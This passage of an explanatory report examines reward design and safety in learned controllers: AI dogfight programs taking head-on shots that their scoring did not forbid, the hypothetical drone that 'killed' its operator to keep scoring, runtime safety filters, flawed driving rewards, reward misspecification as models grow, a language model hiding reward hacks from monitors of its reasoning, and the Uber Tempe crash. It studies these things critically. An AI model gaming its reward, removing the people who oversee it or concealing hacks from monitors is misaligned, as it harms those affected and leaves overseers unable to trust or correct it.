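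The shaping terms seem to have helped. One version of the choosing policy, trained with only the damage terms in its reward, finished 300 test fights with 91 more wins than losses. Two later versions chose from the same three policies but had the aim and altitude terms restored, and they finished 119 and 126 ahead. Their starting positions in training also differed slightly, so the terms may not account for the whole gain.

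DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend. Their laboratory trained its programs mainly by starting with easy fights and moving to harder ones, which can make shaping unnecessary.

### Why the programs attacked head-on

Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired as the two aircraft neared each other and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and that it scored 213 kills against other programs and suffered 16 losses.

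Human pilots train under rules that forbid this. The U.S. Navy training materials *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* require pilots to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft, set a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking with the gun, and prohibit head-on gun attacks. They allow head-on passes, with a procedure for which side each aircraft takes. Other Navy training material bans gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose because of the risk of a mid-air collision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Air Force instructions set similar limits. The program did not have to follow them, which gave it an advantage over a pilot who had trained under them for years.

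The scoring left out the rules against flying too close. Pope and colleagues list damage and low altitude as the ways to lose, but not collision. The contest's damage formula also gave its highest values at ranges of 500 to 1,000 feet, where the Navy bans gun attacks. Lockheed's own damage reward faded out below about 1,000 feet, so its shooter policies neither gained nor lost reward by flying closer. The control zone policy had a penalty for getting too close, but it applied only behind the opponent, not in a head-on pass.

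The altitude limit was in both the contest rules and the reward, and the program Lockheed entered never lost by flying too low in its 300 test fights. The designers could have written a similar penalty for the 500-foot bubble. Pope and colleagues' reward directly explains only their own program, and Heron's reward may have been different, but the contest scored both programs the same way.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether the designers wanted to win the contest, which the programs did, or to build a pilot that the Air Force could use. The score was flawed for the second goal because it did not account for losing the aircraft in a collision or in the debris of its target.

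The tactic also depended on perfect information. At 1,000 feet, 1 degree spans about 17 feet, so a position error of 20 feet could spoil the aim. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), a DARPA commentator describes the program's aiming as "superhuman", but some of that ability probably came from the simulator. With realistic sensors, the head-on attack would have been less effective, and training might have produced a different policy.

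### The drone that "killed" its operator

A much more famous story about a military reward function appeared in May 2023, when the Royal Aeronautical Society published a summary of a conference in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a simulated drone that was assigned to destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. Hamilton said that because the drone earned points for destroying sites, it killed the operator, who sometimes refused permission. He said that when its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

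The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

The story involved no simulator, training run or policy, so it is not evidence of how any trained system has behaved. It illustrates the argument that if a reward counts destroyed targets and gives no weight to permission, removing the person who withholds permission can raise the score. A real program could learn this only if its simulator let it attack the operator and keep scoring afterwards, and if it happened to try this during training. The second half of the story, in which a patch leads to a new exploit, resembles the carbon-atom case that Lehman and colleagues collected, but that case came from a search that was actually run.

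The original account of the drone also omitted details needed to check it, such as the reward formula, the simulator and the number of runs. Pope and colleagues published their formulas, and the contest was broadcast live. Their agents that took head-on shots are better evidence than the drone story that a learned pilot will ignore a rule its reward leaves out.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

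In December 2022, learned programs first flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations supplied programs, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron. The programs flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager reported no major problems but noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

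Running an AI pilot on a different graphics processor can change the result of a simulated fight. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different processors. The program issued 50 commands per simulated second, so these differences accumulated and turned some wins into losses. To remove the effect, the team trained its policies with rounded inputs and commands. In real flight, sensors, wind and the response of the control surfaces introduce far larger differences.

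The X-62A's design reduced part of the gap between simulation and flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a Lockheed engineer explaining that a program can send the aircraft the same commands it would send to a simulated model. An ordinary fighter has no such interface, so moving a program to one would probably take more work.

The teams also kept changing the software during testing. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The War Zone describes almost daily reprogramming. These figures do not separate changes to the learned programs from changes to the software around them, and a count of code lines may not capture changes to the numbers a neural network learns in training, which mostly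 determine its behaviour. Still, they show that the software needed further changes after it moved from the simulator to the aircraft. Each change also weakens the evidence from earlier flights, because the next flight tests somewhat different software.

The aircraft has a separate layer of protection, called "safety trips," that monitors limits on how it may fly, helps it avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restricts the use of weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this system with letting engineers update a program after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

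In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then tested attacks and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The distance was four times the minimum separation allowed in training and 20 times the separation in Heron's closest simulator passes.

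The test team reported no violations of the training rules. That is a good result for the whole system, which included the learned program, the safety trips and the safety pilot, but it does not show that the program would have kept to the rules on its own. The commandant of the Test Pilot School, Colonel James Valpiani, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned programs for flight-critical systems. The Air Force News Service's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A in May 2024.

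### A filter that changes unsafe commands

A safety trip switches the experimental program off. A newer kind of runtime assurance changes the program's commands only as much as safety requires. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For an altitude floor, h can be the height above the floor. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the usual condition:

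rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. If α(h) is 0.1h per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 200 feet it may descend at only 20 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. The filter repeatedly selects, from the commands that satisfy this condition, the one closest to the requested command.

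This calculation is demanding for a fighter, whose motion involves many connected quantities. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, developed a simpler method for the X-62A, which works in three steps:

1. The filter predicts the aircraft's path if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately. The backup is a level 180-degree turn.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that path, and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn.
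3. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command.

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a forbidden area and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. When βh is 3, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft rolls towards the area at 56 degrees per second. When βh is 1, λ is 0.37 and the rate falls to about 31. When the margin is zero, the backup has full control.

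The monitor needs to predict the path of the backup manoeuvre. A common alternative is to predict where the untrusted controller will take the aircraft over the next few seconds and switch to the backup if that path is unsafe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule does not guarantee safety, because the switch can come too late. For example, an aircraft diving at 500 feet per second might need 2,000 feet to level out, but a monitor that looks three seconds ahead would raise the alarm only 1,500 feet above the altitude floor.

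Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on five flights in September 2024, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. A pilot tried to break the limits, for instance by climbing toward a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descending toward a floor of 18,700 feet. The researchers report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g.

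The filter capped the commanded acceleration at 4 g, but the measured acceleration slightly exceeded that limit because the controls responded less smoothly than the model assumed. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, and the mathematical guarantee applies only to the model. Capping the command below 4 g would probably prevent the excess. The filter also intervened quite far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

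Singletary and colleagues designed the filter for both human and AI pilots, but a human flew all the tests. A learned policy might push against a limit in ways the test pilot did not try. The tests also did not include avoiding other aircraft, which the researchers leave to future work. The results therefore do not show that the filter could have prevented Heron's near-collisions.

### Analysing the hazards of a learned autopilot

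Adding a filter creates new interactions between components. Hobbs and colleagues studied these interactions for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a learned autopilot joins formation with a human-piloted aircraft. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the autopilot's aircraft inside the test area. If the test used the X-62A, one of two candidate aircraft, the system would also include that aircraft's safety trips and a safety pilot.

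The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding possible accidents, even ones in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it is given in the wrong situation, not given when needed, given too early or too late, or continued for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe command, they identify scenarios that could cause it and requirements that would prevent it.

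The design of Have Leash shows why this is useful. A safety trip disconnects the learned autopilot and the filter together. If the filter turned hard to avoid the other aircraft and the turn exceeded a trip's limit, the aircraft would lose its automatic collision avoidance mid-manoeuvre and the safety pilot would have to finish the turn, even though the network, the filter and the trip had all worked correctly. The analysis took place before anyone built the system, when the design was easiest to change, but it cannot show how often such a sequence would occur.

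Hobbs and colleagues use the filter to enforce the hard limits and train the autopilot to follow "soft" constraints, which are desirable but not required.

### What a filter can repair

A filter can stop a policy trained on a flawed reward from breaking a limit that engineers have specified and the aircraft can measure. For the head-on attacks, it could enforce the 500-foot bubble if it had a good estimate of the other aircraft's position. This would prevent most of the physical danger, and the policy would not need retraining.

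The policy would still steer towards its opponent because its reward would be unchanged. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a fallback controller and the main controller can interfere with each other until the system makes no progress. In a dogfight, the filter might turn the aircraft away on every pass and leave its tail exposed. The filter would also create a distribution shift, because the policy would have had little training in recovering from such turns.

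Engineers can reduce that problem by training the policy with the filter switched on. The policy then learns what happens when it approaches a limit, but it may also learn to rely on the filter. Miller and colleagues point out that this kind of protective layer must stay in place whenever the policy is used.

One proposed method uses reinforcement learning to switch between an untrusted controller and a backup. It changes the reward so that the best switching policy is safe if its total reward is zero or more. This gives engineers a condition to check, which an ordinary penalty for unsafe behaviour does not. But the switch still chooses between existing controllers, and it can avoid only the situations that someone has defined as unsafe.

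A filter does little to correct bad decisions that stay within its limits. If a reward gives too little weight to fuel or to the safety of a friendly aircraft, the policy can make poor choices while h is large and λ is close to zero. Engineers would have to fix the reward itself. If nobody had thought of the 500-foot rule, the filter would have lacked it too. The rule's omission from the reward became obvious when people watched the programs fight.

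Newer training software makes rewards easier to inspect, though engineers still assemble them in much the same way. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for training several aircraft to fight at long range with missiles, adds up separately weighted terms for distance, altitude, speed, survival, missile results and winning, among others. It also penalizes duplicate missile launches, presumably to keep programs from wasting missiles. Engineers can switch off any term by setting its weight to zero, and they can plot how much each one contributes during a fight. That should help them find a term with too much weight, but the plot will not show whether a term is missing.

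## Reward functions for automated driving

A car driven with random control inputs almost never completes a trip, so researchers who train driving policies face much the same problem as Lockheed's team with its fighter. They also have to combine progress, safety, comfort and obeying the law in a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audits published formulas for doing this. Its main method, which requires no training run, is to calculate the score a formula would give to particular trips and check whether people would rank those trips in the same order.

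The audit covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. Thirteen were all the team could find in leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six came from respected venues that specialise in driving. The team picked ten papers arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to their authors for missing details. The reward functions come from research, mostly in simulators, so the audit does not show what any company uses in its cars.

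Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the eight studied closely gave a safety guarantee |
| Wrong ranking | A bad trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
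| Excessive risk | A crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward and that policies learn | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained policy looks right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
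| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Let p be the probability that a trip ends in a crash. A policy that drives has an average score of

(1 − p) × R_success + p × R_crash

and a car that stays parked scores R_idle. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even crash probability. Driving scores higher than staying parked whenever

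p < (R_success − R_idle) / (R_success − R_crash)

Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0 and a crash costs 100. The break-even probability is 10/110, or one crash in 11 trips. If each trip is 20 km long, a car that crashes once every 220 km scores as well as one that never leaves its parking space, and a car that crashes slightly less often scores better. (Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, which would make the figure 210 km.)

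For seven of the nine rewards, a trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked, so parking is never the better choice, however likely a crash is. One of these rewards appeared in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage, the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful 1 km trip scores 1,003 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, and a parked car scores 0. In another paper, a collision deducts 10 points, about what the car earns in a fifth of a second at its highest-scoring speed. A third reward in this group was for a racing video game, so road safety standards do not apply to it.

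A completed trip still scores highest, so these rewards do not train a car to crash on purpose. Under the CARLA formula, the main deterrent to crashing is the loss of further progress. That deterrent shrinks as the car nears its destination, which no one would choose. A crash 500 metres from the end loses the car about 500 points, while a crash 10 metres from the end loses it about 10, plus 2 if the car has left its lane.

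The other two rewards score a crash lower than staying parked, so they have a meaningful break-even rate. One was for driving through crowds on maps 40 metres across. A car lost 1 point per second, a little for each acceleration, and about 2,300 points for hitting someone at its average speed, which was close to walking pace. A successful trip scored −31, and standing still until the time limit scored −120. The break-even rate was about one crash in 26 trips, or one per 1.02 km. The other reward, for crossing junctions, gave 1 point for success and −10 for a collision, so its break-even rate was about one crash in six trips, or one per 0.11 km.

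Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crash rates for American drivers, which were lowest at ages 50 to 60 and highest at 16 to 17. They also estimated the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the sober rate by 37. Under the strictest reward in the audit, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking. That ratio implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

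The comparison is rough because police seldom record a bump at walking pace, and trips of 20 to 40 metres through a junction or a crowd are riskier per kilometre than ordinary driving. But trip length alone does not explain the gap. If the crowd-driving reward's break-even rate of one crash in 26 trips applied to trips of 20 km, the car could still crash every 510 km.

### Choosing the weights

All eight research groups that described their design process wrote the reward function as a weighted sum and adjusted it until the trained policy behaved acceptably. The developers of ACAS X also tuned their costs over many versions, but they judged each version against separate measures of safety and alerts. Knox and colleagues object mainly to changing the definition of the task to suit the program being trained. Weights tuned this way may work only with one training method and one length of training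 run, and researchers often train longer once they have settled on a reward. Knox and colleagues accept adjustments when observed behaviour teaches the designers something new about what they want.

One alternative is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights and people who disagree can see which values they dispute. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10 and a parked car is worth nothing, the break-even probability of a fatal crash is about one in 1.16 million trips, or one per 23 million km if each trip is 20 km.

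Using money as the unit of reward does not determine what to measure. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed. Under that definition, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Obedience to the law was even harder to measure, because fines, lost time and imprisonment have no common unit and laws vary by region.

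### Why a larger penalty can stop the car

The obvious response to a lenient reward is to raise the crash penalty. For 20 km trips, the sober teenager's rate of one crash per 75,000 km equals one crash in 3,750 trips. If a successful trip earns 10 points and staying parked earns 0, the penalty must be 37,490 points for driving at that crash rate to break even with parking.

A half-trained policy might crash on one trip in 20. With a penalty of 100, it averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, so driving scores higher than parking and training continues. With a penalty of 37,490, it averages about −1,865 points, and training will favour policies that stay parked. Parking is the right decision for a car this dangerous, but a parked car collects no experience of driving, so the policy may never become good enough for driving to score higher than parking.

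Penalizing the car for standing still does not solve the problem. With a 50-point penalty, parking would still score far better than driving under this policy, and the break-even crash rate would rise to 60/37,500, or one crash in 625 trips. The finished car could therefore crash six times as often as without the penalty and still score better than a parked one.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it as the policy improves. A policy that crashes on one trip in 20 will keep driving under any penalty below 190 points. Once it crashes on only one trip in 1,000, the penalty can be almost 10,000. When the penalty reaches its full value, the policy trains on the reward the designers want. This seems sensible, but the audit did not test it, and a policy could still stop driving if the penalty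 rose too fast for its skill.

### Shaping terms and the best policy

Shaping terms, like lenient crash penalties, are a way to get a car moving during training. The shaping terms in the audited papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and keeping their distance, and penalised them for changing lanes or even for having a turn signal on. These rewards and penalties usually favour good driving, but a car may need to change lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. The racing-game researchers acknowledged that their cars did not take the best path round the track, partly because the reward kept them near the middle, which is the mild loophole listed in the table. Knox and colleagues consider "reward hacking" an unfair name for such cases, because the program has correctly optimised the formula it was given.

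Some shaping terms are harmless in a precise sense. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied terms based on a potential, Φ, which is a number assigned to each situation. The shaping reward for moving from one situation to the next is

F = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

If the training method discounts later rewards, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor. By the theorem, adding F never changes which policy is best.

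The reason is that the terms cancel. Over a trip through situations A, B, C and D, the shaping rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(D) − Φ(C)) = Φ(D) − Φ(A)

The total reward from shaping depends only on the potential at the start and end of a trip. The starting potential is the same for every policy, and the designers set the potential to zero once a trip has ended, however it ended. Shaping therefore adds the same total for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on the original reward. The car still benefits from frequent feedback during the trip.

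For example, let Φ be minus the remaining distance in metres. A car gains a point for each metre towards its destination and loses a point for each metre away from it. Now remove the deduction for moving away:

- Driving 1,000 metres straight to the destination earns 1,000 points, and the trip ends.
- Driving in circles 20 metres across earns 20 points per lap, so the car is ahead after 51 laps and never needs to arrive.

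With the deduction restored, each lap earns exactly zero. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not based on a potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary: any other kind of added term can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designers know more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.)

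The rule about endings is easy to overlook. CARLA's progress term has the right form while the car is moving, but the formula makes no correction when the trip ends. If the designers meant the term only as guidance, a car that crashed after 500 metres of a 1 km trip should also have received the other 500 points of shaping reward, and a car that never moved should have received all 1,000. This counterintuitive correction would remove any advantage that shaping gives to crashing over parking. The original reward would then need an adequate crash penalty of its own.

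Under the theorem, safe shaping does not change which policy is best, even if the original reward is bad. If the original reward has a break-even rate of one crash in 11 trips, the shaped reward has the same rate. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

### More capable policies and lower true reward

A flawed reward can appear to work as long as the policies trained on it are weak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward and a flawed proxy, trained policies on the proxy, and measured them on the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

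In one traffic simulation, a learned policy controls a car joining a highway from a ramp, while simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward is higher when the average journey time is shorter. One plausible proxy rewards high average speed instead. Smaller networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that it never merged. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

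Both averages can rise. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 km to travel.

| | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 24.8 m/s | 122 s |
| Ramp car waits | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.5 m/s | 190 s if it waits 30 minutes, then drives at 30 m/s |

The car waiting on the ramp can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth, but its wait can increase the average journey time without limit.

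As the networks grew, the policy switched from merging to blocking at a certain size, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks. In five cases the true reward fell as the networks became more capable, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. Three of the abrupt cases involved traffic, and the fourth involved setting social distancing rules during an epidemic. An engineer who extrapolated from tests on small networks would have had little warning of such a drop.

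Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In one traffic experiment, the researchers kept the network the same size but gave the policy finer control over acceleration. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In a video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

In the fifth case, a policy observes a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give, based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. The simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The proxy measures medical risk, and the "true" reward measures the patient's expected costs, with $1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low blood sugar and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and the total cost was higher.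 At those prices, preventing one emergency visit pays for about 4,200 extra units.

Whether this is a failure is debatable, because it depends on whose goal counts. The proxy did what its name suggests, and many patients and doctors would choose the safer treatment, but Pan and colleagues present low cost as the goal of a patient with little money. The traffic result is a more convincing example of failure because hardly anyone would want a car stranded on a ramp.

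Four of the nine proxies did no measurable harm. In another version of the video game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the true reward, the game score. So greater capability does not always expose a flaw. A high correlation between proxy and true reward is not sufficient protection, because the two were strongly and positively correlated in most of the harmful cases, even under the fully trained policies. The exception was the proxy that replaced journey time with speed, which was negatively correlated with the true reward.

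Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, a detector should give the problematic one the higher anomaly score. The three published detectors did so between 45% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None was reliable on all five tasks, as each scored below 60% on at least one. The exact percentages are uncertain because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

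Far more capable systems still exploit flawed rewards, and training that acts on their written reasoning can teach them to conceal the exploitation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's safety card in which Google estimates the effect of training on that reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over that run, the use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, whereas such discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its answers associated with hacking became 26%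 more common, so hacking had probably increased, although an engineer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, training can penalise a policy for moving too far from that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) turns this idea into a definition and a method. It starts with a reference policy that already behaves acceptably and assumes that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated in the situations that policy encounters. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation is assumed only for situations the reference policy encounters, and optimisation can take the new policy outside them, which creates a distribution shift.

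Their method maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave. For each combination of situation and action, the difference between the shares of time the two policies spend there is squared and divided by the reference policy's share, and the results are added up to give χ².

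Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp and a new policy spends 50%. If nothing else matters, χ² is about 24 and its square root is 4.9. With a correlation of 0.8, λ is 0.6σ, so the new policy must raise the average proxy reward by almost three standard deviations to justify the change. If the shares were 10% and 20% instead, the required gain would be 0.2 standard deviations. Dividing by the reference policy's share makes the penalty largest for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, where there is least evidence that the proxy can be trusted.

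If the assumptions hold, any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this formula also has a higher true reward. The usual alternative compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but not the situations those actions lead to. It can therefore miss a gradual failure, such as a car that brakes slightly harder than normal at every step and eventually stops.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in several simulated environments, including some from Pan and colleagues' study. Penalising differences in the situations visited led to better true reward in every environment. Penalising differences in actions was hard to tune in some environments because it either failed to prevent hacking or left little room to improve on the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition with robust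 optimisation, which generally means choosing the option that does best in the worst case consistent with what is known.

The guarantee depends on r, and estimating r requires measuring the true reward, at least for the reference policy's behaviour. The χ² value is also approximate in practice, because a neural network has to estimate it from samples. For a car, the reference policy could come from recorded human driving. The penalty would then discourage blocking a ramp, but it would also discourage safe manoeuvres that human drivers rarely make.

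## Driverless cars on public roads

Knox and colleagues calculated break-even crash rates from formulas used in research, mostly on simulated cars. Accident investigations and recall filings are better evidence of what happens on public roads. However, companies seldom disclose in them what data their software was trained on, so it is usually impossible to tell from these documents whether distribution shift caused a failure.

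### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

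The road was dry and had street lights. Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph, so the accident happened inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path by combining a typical goal for that class, such as continuing along the lane, with the object's earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It also gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

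| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
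| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have avoided her without the right label, because her successive positions showed that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When it classified her as a bicycle for the second time, 2.5 seconds before the collision, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact,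 based on the recorded speeds. The car could have stopped in about 42 m within its normal braking limits.

The NTSB traced the wrong predictions to the software's design. The classifier's training data may also have included few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the investigators' account does not establish that, so the evidence for distribution shift is weak.

### The delay before braking

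Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the second began.

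After the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, because a car that stops suddenly for no reason may injure its passengers or cause the car behind to hit it. Other vehicles had struck Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

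The delay had much the same effect as a weight in a reward function, although no one had trained the car on a reward that included these risks. Suppose only one in 1,000 detected emergencies is real, a needless emergency stop carries a penalty of 1 point, and a one-second delay in a real emergency carries a penalty of 100. Per 1,000 detections, braking immediately would add up to 999 penalty points and waiting would add up to 100, so waiting is better. If the penalty for delay in a real emergency is 10,000 points instead, braking immediately is much better. The developers of ACAS X faced a similar choice between late alerts and unnecessary ones, but they wrote down the penalties and tested them.

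The right choice also depends on the operator, because waiting is less dangerous if an attentive operator can brake during the delay. In Tempe, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB identified her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

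Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the system's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The system limited how quickly braking could build up, so it could not have slowed the car more in that time. Uber later quadrupled this limit, and with the higher limit the collision speed would have been about 23 mph.

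Uber also removed the delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In a simulation of the accident with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. But engineers had just studied this accident, so the simulation does not show how well the car would handle a different unusual pedestrian. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is much easier than driving at 45 mph.

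The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, the companies fixed both problems and kept the Volvo system on as an independent backup to the experimental software.

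### Cruise's response to a collision

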